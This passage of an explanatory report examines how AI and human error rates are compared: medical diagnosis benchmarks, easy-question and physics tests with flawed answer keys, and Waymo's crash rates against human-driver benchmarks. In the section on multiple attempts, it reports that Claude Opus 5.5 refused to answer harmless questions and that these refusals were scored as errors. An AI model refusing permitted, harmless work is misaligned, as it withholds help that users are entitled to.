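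4. If the published case contains no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the rest of the case, with no sign that it is invented.
5. Another program adds up the cost, using one American health system's price list plus $300 for each visit.
6. A second language model, the judge, compares the diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as right, and means that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

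In pilot runs, the gatekeeper replied that missing results were not available. This revealed that the real doctors had never ordered the test, and discouraged anyone taking a different but sensible route. Having the gatekeeper invent results solved that problem, and doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found none that leaked the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and invents results that agree with it. In a sample transcript that Nori and colleagues published, a biopsy and bone X-rays pointed to a rare disease, and the gatekeeper invented both. The human doctors could get such results too, but only by thinking of the right specialised test, so the invented results probably helped the AI systems more.

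The judge was OpenAI's o3, which also produced the best diagnoses, so it might have been lenient with its own answers. Microsoft's doctors regraded 112 diagnoses to check. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to unnecessary spending and one checks the others' work. In the version that reached 85.5% accuracy, several panels worked on each case independently, and another panel chose among their answers.

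| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Share right | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, individually | newest 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | all 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | all 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as one panel, with limited spending | all 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as one panel, with unlimited spending | all 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 as several panels | all 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

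The best of the 21 doctors got 41% right.

### What the doctors' 20% measures

Microsoft told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. Nori and colleagues did this because the published cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries. They also wanted to measure what the doctors could do by themselves, which King and Nori call "raw human performance".

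Unaided doctors are a sensible baseline for comparing ability but a poor one for deciding how to diagnose patients, because doctors with a baffling case look things up and ask colleagues. Blocking the journal that contained the answers and supplying an offline textbook would have kept the answers out of reach while still letting doctors look things up.

Most of these cases also called for a specialist, and none of the 21 doctors was one. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. With such a patient, a primary care doctor's job is mostly to notice that something is seriously wrong and refer the patient to someone who knows more. Nori and colleagues ask whether to compare such systems with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. Hospital teams must have solved nearly all of these cases, since the journal normally publishes a case only after doctors have found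 the answer. The cases are therefore ones that a hospital can solve but a lone generalist usually can't. On average, about 14 doctors attempted each of the 56 cases, so researchers could combine their answers into a committee answer and compare it with those of the simulated panels.

Memorisation is a weaker objection. Some models may have trained on the journal's cases despite the paywall, but the doctors saw only the 56 newest, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems did slightly better on those 56 than on the full 304.

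The lack of ordinary patients is harder to excuse. Nobody in the benchmark is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so it can't measure false alarms. Primary care doctors learn to expect common illnesses because that is what most of their patients have. This habit helps them in a clinic but lowers their scores on a test full of rare diseases, while a system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would lose very little. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their system's lead would carry over to everyday cases. The result is still good evidence that o3 knows far more about rare diseases than a generalist working from memory.

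### A test made of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did the opposite and built a test from questions most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of expert-level questions.

Each question had to pass two filters. At least one of five leading models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts, and at least three of four people, working with pen and paper, had to get it right. Of 315 questions that passed the first filter, 64 failed the second. A check for ambiguous wording and similar faults removed another 115, leaving 136. People got 80.3% of the answers right on the 315 questions and 90.8% on the final 136.

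Part of that rise is luck, because the filter keeps questions on which those four people happened to do well. If each person had an 80.3% chance of solving every question, keeping only the questions that at least three of the four solved would still raise the measured score to about 88%, but four new people would score about 80% on those same questions. The questions did differ in difficulty, so some of the rise is real, but 90.8% is probably too high an estimate of how other people would do.

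The filters also changed the mix of skills being tested. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 categories of question by how well people did on all the candidate questions, and again by how well 18 models did on the surviving ones. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders, so the categories that were easy for people tended to be hard for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest categories for people. So dropping the questions people fail also tends to drop the ones models are good at. The filters removed three categories entirely, including date arithmetic.

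The test's filters favoured people, but the best models still did better than a typical person. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single attempt, against 90.8% for people. The comparison is loose, because the models also answered three reworded variants of each question and the people didn't.

### Drawing tasks from real work

Microsoft's cases were chosen because they had puzzled doctors, and the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were chosen because AI models had got them wrong. Neither set is a good guide to whether people or AI make fewer mistakes in routine work. For that, the test needs a sample of the tasks that come up on the job, such as every tenth patient who arrives. The emergency-room experiment with 76 randomly chosen patients came much closer to this, although it included only people whom the hospital admitted.

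The mix of cases matters whenever the two sides have different strengths. If *r* is the share of very hard cases, then

overall accuracy = *r* × accuracy on hard cases + (1 − *r*) × accuracy on ordinary cases

In Microsoft's results, generalist doctors got about 20% of very hard cases right and the AI system about 80%. Suppose that on ordinary cases the doctors get 90% right and the system 88%. If 1 patient in 100 is a very hard case, the doctors are ahead overall, 89.3% to 87.9%. If it is 1 in 20, the system is ahead, 87.6% to 86.5%. They are equal at about 3 in 100. The system's 60-point lead on a test of only very hard cases is therefore of little use to a hospital unless it knows what share of its patients are such cases.

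In a random sample, most cases are easy for both humans and AI, so researchers need a great many to find a difference, and rare but dangerous conditions may not appear at all. They can deliberately include extra hard cases and then weight each group by its real share of the work, but this requires knowing those shares, which many hospitals and companies have never counted.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to make their theoretical physics tasks representative. They asked experts for unpublished calculations related to current research and kept problems that AI could already solve, which many test makers discard. Contributors often took a problem from a recent paper of their own and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A leading expert in the right field would typically need about a day or less per problem, and a physicist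 from a neighbouring field much longer. Given internet access, GPT-6 Astra got the final answer right on 49 of the 50 problems. But Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. Even a fair sample of such calculations covers only part of a physicist's work.

### Points for long lists

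The widest gap that Brodeur and colleagues found between AI and doctors was on five written cases about managing a patient's care. OpenAI's o1-preview, the early version of o1, had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary references. The doctors' scores and the marking scheme came from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 92 doctors had an hour for the five cases and half of them could use GPT-4. Graders gave points for each suitable item in an answer and took none away for wrong ones.

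The critique by allenlimd describes the scoring of one question, about a patient with unexplained weight loss. The marking scheme has 22 items worth 19 points in total, and a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as checking whether the patient has enough to eat. Ordering unnecessary tests loses no points. A question about antibiotics lists some wrong choices that earn zero, but a doctor who leaves the item out also gets zero.

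Simple arithmetic shows why this favours long answers. Suppose a suitable item earns one point and an unsuitable one costs *c* points. Adding an item that has a probability *p* of being suitable raises the expected score only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong item loses a full point, the best strategy is to list only items that are more likely than not to be suitable. If it loses a quarter of a point, the threshold drops to 20%. If there is no penalty, the best strategy is to list everything. In another experiment, o1-preview suggested more than 30 tests and consultations, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. The graders gave the plan one point out of two, for "helpful". For a real patient, the needless tests would have caused pain, delay and expense.

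It's less clear how much of the 55-point gap comes from answer length. Goh and colleagues found that answers in their trial scored about 0.3 points more for every 100 extra characters. At that rate, a 55-point gap would require about 18,000 extra characters, or some 3,000 words, and the scheme capped the points available for each question. GPT-4, which could also write long answers, scored only 42% on the same cases. But different graders marked the doctors and o1-preview, and the trend among hurried doctors may not apply to a model that writes exhaustive answers. A better test would cap the length of every answer, mix the doctors' answers with the model's, and have the same graders mark them all without knowing who wrote which.

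Length also matters when the task is to name a disease. On 101 published cases, o1-preview's first answer was right 66.3% of the time, and the right answer was somewhere in its top ten 81.2% of the time. On a larger set of 143 cases, Brodeur and colleagues could have reported any of three figures for the same lists:

| What counts as right | o1-preview's score |
|---|---|
| The first diagnosis is correct | 52% |
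| The correct diagnosis is anywhere in the list | 78% |
| The list contains the correct diagnosis or something close or helpful | 98% |

A list's chance of containing the right answer is the sum of its entries' chances, so adding an entry can never lower the score. A fair comparison therefore needs the same limit on list length for everyone, like the five diagnoses allowed in the emergency-room experiment. Longer lists alone don't explain o1-preview's lead over the doctors on the 101 cases, because it did better than the earlier human baseline on first answers as well as on the top ten.

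How long a list of possible diagnoses should be depends on its use. A doctor who wants a reminder of what else to consider can cope with ten suggestions, but patients have to be treated for one thing at a time. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital notes for poisoned patients, shows how this choice can change whether AI or doctors do better. DeepSeek scored nearly full marks for listing the diseases to consider, but the doctors were significantly better at naming the actual diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the right diagnosis in its list without putting it first.

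### When the answer key is wrong

Every scoring rule assumes that the reference standard is right. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their 50 physics problems didn't specify a convention, so more than one number was a legitimate answer, and they had to widen the answer key. A few faults like these hardly matter when a model gets half the questions wrong, but they could account for most of its apparent errors when it gets 98% right.

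Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check six widely used physics tests. On three of these, the physicists examined 152 cases that had counted as model errors and blamed the model for only four. The rest were faults in the question, the answer key or the grading. One of these faulty cases was a student-level problem about a rope around three balls. The key gave the tension as √6*P*/18 and the model answered *P*/(3√6), which is equal, but the grading program compared the written expressions and gave the model zero.

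The table shows how the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed once the physicists had corrected the grading and repaired or dropped faulty questions. The last column multiplies each score by the number of questions:

| Test | Questions before and after | Score before and after | Average number right before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
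| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.2 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.7 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol had given correct answers that were marked wrong. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the number of right answers fell slightly, and the score rose because there were 86 fewer questions. Dropping an unanswerable question is reasonable. But on four of the six tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so an answer that matched a wrong key would still count as right. The corrected scores are therefore probably a little too high. Checking a random sample of the answers marked right would show by how much.

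Medical records can also be wrong or incomplete as an answer key. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on cases from hospital records, then had doctors review 181 of the cases without knowing which diagnosis came from the AI. In 4.4% of these cases, the doctors considered the AI's diagnosis valid even though it disagreed with the hospital's. One patient had an inflamed pouch of fat next to the bowel, which both the AI and the radiologist identified, but the hospital's coding system had no code for it, so the record gave a different bowel disease. The systems got between 10% and 15% of cases wrong according to the records, so perhaps a third of those apparent errors were valid diagnoses.

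Errors in the answer key can also hide how far apart AI and human error rates are. Suppose a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, and both the system and the person lose the mark on every one of those questions. A system with a true error rate of 2% will have a measured rate of 11.8%, and a person with a true rate of 10% will have a measured rate of 19%. A fivefold difference then looks less than twofold. If the people tested share the key writers' misconceptions, they'll lose fewer marks and the gap will look smaller still.

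### Matching information, time, money and attempts

Meehl required clinicians and formulas to work from the same data, but giving a person and a language model the same file doesn't give them the same information. Chandra and colleagues ran their physics problems with and without internet access. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 98% to 92%, and the average change across the models was small. They concluded that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A physicist who had to adapt a calculation from a paper without being able to read it would presumably lose much more than six points. Microsoft's ban on references likewise hampered the doctors a lot and the models very little.

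People in these tests also work faster than they would on a real case. Microsoft asked the doctors in its study to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, while the original patients' doctors could wait for results and think again. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, each extra minute was associated with a score about 0.6 points higher, so doubling the roughly 11 minutes spent per case might have added about 7 points, far too little to close a 55-point gap. The extra time may not have caused the higher scores, since more careful doctors probably take longer anyway.

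Spending is easier to match. The system with the 85.5% headline score spent more than twice as much per patient as the doctors. But a version with a spending limit spent less than the doctors and still got about 80% right, so spending doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. These figures cover tests and visits but not running the model, which costs about 15 cents per case.

The number of attempts can change the result even when everything else is equal. Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question several times, along with its three variants, and scored the answers in several ways:

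| Scoring rule | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt is right | 97.8% | 91.2% | 68.7% |
| At least one of four attempts is right | 97.9% | 94.2% | 83.6% |
| All four attempts are right | 97.5% | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| All four attempts are right on a question and its three variants | 92.4% | 63.0% | 18.6% |

People got 90.8% right with one attempt each. Claude Opus 5.5 does about as well on one attempt, better if at least one of four attempts must be right, and worse if all four must be. Kelly and colleagues counted its refusals to answer harmless questions as errors. Counting those and its other missing answers as correct would raise its all-four score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

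Counting the best of four attempts makes sense only if someone can easily recognise the right answer, as a programmer can by running the code. Microsoft's system with several panels made extra attempts fairly, because it had to settle on one diagnosis without knowing which was right. Those attempts raised its score only 3.6 points above a single panel's. For work that nobody checks, the stricter rules are more relevant, since one wrong answer in sixteen may do damage.

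The stricter rules have no human baseline yet, because Kelly and colleagues had each person answer each question only once. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right each time, all sixteen answers would be right only about 21% of the time, far below the 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The true figure for people is surely higher, because someone who counts the mugs correctly once will usually do it again.

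## How are driverless cars compared with human drivers?

In the medical tests, researchers picked the cases and gave them to both the AI and the humans. Driverless cars have no chosen set of cases, so researchers count crashes on public roads and divide by the miles driven. Miles stand for opportunities for error, and crashes for errors. This is a rough fit, because careless drivers can go years without a crash and careful drivers sometimes have crashes that other people cause.

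Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers in several American cities and updates its published crash and mileage figures every few months. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and by its count they had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas. The size of that gap depends heavily on how Waymo works out the human rate.

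### Scrapes on one side, police reports on the other

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required operators of driverless cars to report their crashes. Until an amendment in June 2025, they had to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage. One company filed a report because a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

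Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes than driverless car operators do. In California and Texas the police expect a report if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds $1,000, but many drivers don't report even those crashes, often to protect their insurance premiums. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

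The measured human crash rate depends heavily on how crashes are recorded. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) lists three figures for San Francisco. The rate from police records was 5.86 crashed vehicles per million miles, or 10.49 after adding an estimate of unreported crashes. Another study, which used sensors on a fleet made up mostly of ride-hailing cars, found a rate of 64.9. Ride-hailing cars may crash more than most, but much of the difference must come from minor collisions that nobody reported to the police. An operator that reports every scrape could look worse than human drivers by the first figure and many times better by the third.

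### How Waymo works out the human rate

Waymo avoids the problem of scrapes by concentrating on more serious crashes. For injury crashes, the calculation has five steps:

1. Waymo takes its own injury crashes from its reports to NHTSA. A crash counts if anyone involved reports an injury, whether or not that person was in the Waymo car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either.
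2. For the human side, it takes police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It drops freeways from both sides.
3. It counts crashed vehicles and divides by the miles that such vehicles drove in those counties.
4. It raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, never reach the police.
5. It reweights the human rate to match the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

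The third step avoids confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate is per vehicle, so comparing it with 1.9 would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

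The fourth step divides by the share of crashes that do reach the police:

corrected rate = police-reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

This raises the human rate by about 47%. The 32% comes from police and insurance data and a national telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by city but gives no margin of error.

The fifth step is a weighted average:

benchmark = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

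Here *h* is the human crash rate in each small area of the city and *w* is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. The city's rate is then 2.8. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the right human rate to compare it with is 5.2. In practice the effect of this weighting seems to be much smaller. Kusano and colleagues used county rates without it, and Waymo's current benchmarks for the same three cities are only 8% to 15% higher than theirs.

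The table gives injury crashes per million miles through June 2026. The last column removes the fourth step by multiplying each human rate by 0.68:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
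| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The lower figure probably understates the reduction, because Waymo's own count includes every alleged injury. The best evidence that the corrected figure is about right comes from crashes in which an airbag goes off. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for these, because nobody has estimated how many go unreported, and it still finds 82% fewer (0.29 per million miles against 1.61). If human drivers leave some of them unreported, as Waymo thinks likely, the true gap is wider.

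The human benchmark varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. The reduction is therefore larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles mostly because the human rates differ.

The overall percentages have been stable lately. Waymo's June post (2026), which covered 220 million miles through March, gave the same 82% for injuries and airbags. In that post, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whose team ran the San Francisco sensor study, said the consistency across locations supported the conclusions. Earlier results were much less certain. In 2023 Kusano and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human rate, but from only about three crashes in 7.1 million miles.

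### Fault and rear-end crashes

Waymo counts every injury crash its cars are in, no matter who caused it. It says that fault is a legal question. Counting every crash also makes the comparison fairer, because the human benchmark includes drivers who weren't at fault. If one driver is to blame in each two-car crash, about half of the vehicles in the benchmark had blameless drivers. Excluding blameless crashes for Waymo but not for humans would make a car that drove exactly like a person look about twice as safe.

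Rear-end crashes show how much this matters. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number expected if people had driven the same miles:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an estimated one-sixth or so of human drivers'. In most of Waymo's, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS study of crashes from 2021 to 2024, reports separate rates for striking and being struck. For human drivers, both rates were 0.43 per million miles. They have to be equal because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. Waymo's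 cars struck another car from behind at a rate of 0.04 per million miles, 91% lower than the human rate, and were struck from behind at a rate of 0.26, 40% lower.

Waymo's cars are estimated to be hit from behind less often than human drivers, although the estimate rests on only 13 crashes and is just about compatible with no difference. Some suspect that driverless cars brake abruptly and other drivers run into them, but if that were a serious problem, Waymo's cars should be hit from behind more often than human drivers.

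A harder problem is that Teoh and colleagues worked out who struck whom from descriptions written by the operators. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tested how much such descriptions can mislead. Jang had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, code each crash from its description. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded elsewhere on the form showed that the driverless car had done the striking. The model coded only 7 of these that way, although it was instructed to use the points of contact and ignore blame. The same descriptions may also mislead people.

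Jang therefore used the damage fields to compare rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Driverless cars hit another vehicle in about 12 crashes for every 100 in which another vehicle hit them, with a margin of error from 5 to 23. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found a similar ratio for Waymo, with 2 crashes in which its car hit another vehicle and 13 in which its car was hit, so the operators' wording doesn't seem to have distorted that result much.

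### The insurers' count

Teoh and colleagues used none of Waymo's corrections. They removed from the driverless side any crash that people wouldn't normally report, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human side. They started with 1,692 reports from all operators and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, involved a human driving the car, or weren't really crashes. They also excluded two that had no usable description, which left 736.

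The three researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the crashes where no two did. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total.

Towing alone is a poor test of how severe a driverless car's crash was, because operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is trivial. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes looked ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

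Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes, over about 50 million miles. The human rate from police reports in the same areas was 4.06 per million miles, so the result depends on which of the 372 to count:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that Waymo had to report | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Judged "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
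| Judged "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The published result is the 68%. Teoh and colleagues counted the "maybe" crashes so as not to flatter Waymo.

Teoh and colleagues' judgments are subjective, but the federal reports allow a rough check. The reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes they judged "no", 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. They took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many. But the "no" group is so large that the percentages add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Police may also take more interest in a driverless car than in an ordinary one. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, correcting it would only change its reduction from 68% to 64%.

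The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

### Why San Francisco gives both 35% and 90%

IIHS found 35% fewer Waymo crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures follow from the data behind them:

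| San Francisco comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all crashes people would report | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, without the correction | 0.67 | 4.56 | 85% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, as published | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

In the same study, counting only injury crashes raises the reduction from 35% to 76%. The area used for the human baseline matters about as much. Teoh and colleagues took their human drivers from the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars in those years stayed roughly within San Francisco, where the streets are much more dangerous than in the region as a whole. They chose the region because official mileage figures exist for it, and separating out the county would have required several assumptions.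 Using police records for the county alone, Kusano and colleagues found a human rate of 5.86. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 73% lower.

Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that Waymo's 35% advantage in the San Francisco region may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. The human figures fit that explanation, since 53% of the crashed vehicles in the region's police records were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix, 41% in Austin and 44% in Los Angeles. Either crashes around San Francisco are unusually harmful, or fewer of the minor ones get into the records. If minor crashes are missing, the human rate there is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than 35%. The opposite may be true in Phoenix, because Arizona's damage threshold was only $300, which brings more minor human crashes into the count.

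Because the city's police records of minor crashes are so incomplete, the injury figures are more reliable. They show a reduction of between 76% and 90% for Waymo.

### Cars with nobody inside

A car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted involved an empty car. Twenty-five of those 31 crashes (81%) damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers (55%).

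The other 21 crashes caused or may have caused an injury. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, the total would have been about 29, or 38% more. As a rough adjustment, raising Waymo's published injury rate by 38% takes it from 0.67 to 0.92 and lowers the reduction from 82% to about 75%.

Jang looked at the effect of empty cars across all operators. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of those with human drivers, 28% of driverless crashes overall, and 44% of driverless crashes with passengers aboard. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between 66% and 28%. These figures don't show how often crashes happen.

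Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. The airbag comparison makes it very unlikely that empty seats explain most of the gap. An empty car is also a real safety benefit, because nobody inside can be hurt.

Waymo's mileage also includes miles driven without a passenger. About half of the cars in the crashes were empty, so perhaps half of the miles were too. If so, Waymo has about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human benchmark. This figure is fairer for someone who would otherwise drive their own car, but not for someone who would otherwise take a taxi, since taxis also drive empty.

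If driverless taxis add traffic, total crashes could rise even though each mile is safer. Waymo argues that its cars would have to increase all driving by over 80% for that to happen, but the result depends on which trips they replace. At Waymo's published rates, 100 of its miles produce as many injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles. Total injury crashes therefore fall only if every 100 Waymo miles replace more than 18 human-driven miles. That seems likely for most taxi rides, but not for trips people would otherwise have made by train or not at all.

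### Mileage, roads and remote help

All the rates for Waymo, including those from IIHS, use mileage that the company supplies. NHTSA requires operators to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its miles for small areas of each city, but outsiders can't easily check them. The difference in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million, and an error that large is hard to believe. Jang's method, which doesn't require mileage, shows that single-vehicle crashes and crashes where one car turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This is consistent with Waymo's low rates at intersections, although it can't show that driverless cars crash less often.

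Other companies' secrecy about mileage is a bigger problem. General Motors' Cruise stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian. IIHS judged that people would have reported 35% of Cruise's crashes, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but nobody can calculate Cruise's crash rate without its mileage, and a company with a poor record has little reason to publish its miles. The evidence that driverless cars have fewer crashes than people is therefore evidence about Waymo.

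Both analyses also cover only surface streets, but 22% of human drivers' crashes in the IIHS areas happened on freeways. Waymo has started driving on freeways but has too few miles there for a separate comparison. None of its current cities gets much snow, either.

Even on surface streets, driving conditions differ between Waymo's cars and human drivers. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be milder, so this probably favors Waymo in the comparison. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and late-night driving is riskier. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit and time of day needed to tell how far these differences cancel out.

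Waymo's cars can also contact a human for help in confusing situations, so the crash figures describe the software and remote staff together. That is the right measure for a city deciding whether to allow the service, because the staff are part of it. The figures are weaker evidence that the software alone drives better than people do. The federal data can't be used to separate the software's contribution from the staff's, and they don't distinguish giving advice from steering the car remotely.

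### Deaths and the average driver

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it hasn't driven enough miles. In the IIHS data, about one human-driven vehicle was in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 271 million miles would be expected to have about six vehicles in fatal crashes, but it would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. Having half the expected number would therefore be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

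Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries instead, and its figures imply three such crashes, against about 58 expected from human drivers. This is strong evidence that its cars have fewer severe crashes, but it doesn't show whether the crashes they do have are unusually deadly. Waymo also replayed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people caused all the original crashes, the test leaves out any that only a machine would cause.

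The human benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog, in a headline, calls the human driver a "way too low" safety bar. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a car safe, but point out that the average driver represents how people actually drive. Waymo has also compared its software in simulations with a model of an alert, sober driver, which is closer to the British legal standard of a careful driver. There is no such comparison for crashes per mile, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

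A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Even if sober, attentive drivers had only half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 64% lower than theirs, or 48% lower without correcting for underreporting.

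## Do people and AI systems make the same kinds of mistakes, and which are noticed?

Researchers who compare driverless cars with people can count only crashes that hurt someone, but written work has no such clear cutoff for serious errors. A medical record can leave out something the next doctor needs (an omission), state something wrongly (a commission) or describe something that never happened (a fabrication). Two writers who make the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm, and some errors are much easier to spot than others.

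### Errors in ward-round records

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, the study of notes on poisoned patients at a Chinese hospital, counts errors by type. The emergency ward there keeps progress notes and an attending physician's record for each new patient, and a senior physician then writes an overall assessment after a ward round. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp the first two documents for 256 patients and had each model write the assessment. Three experienced emergency physicians, who didn't know who had written which assessment, checked the models' versions and the real ones against the two earlier documents.

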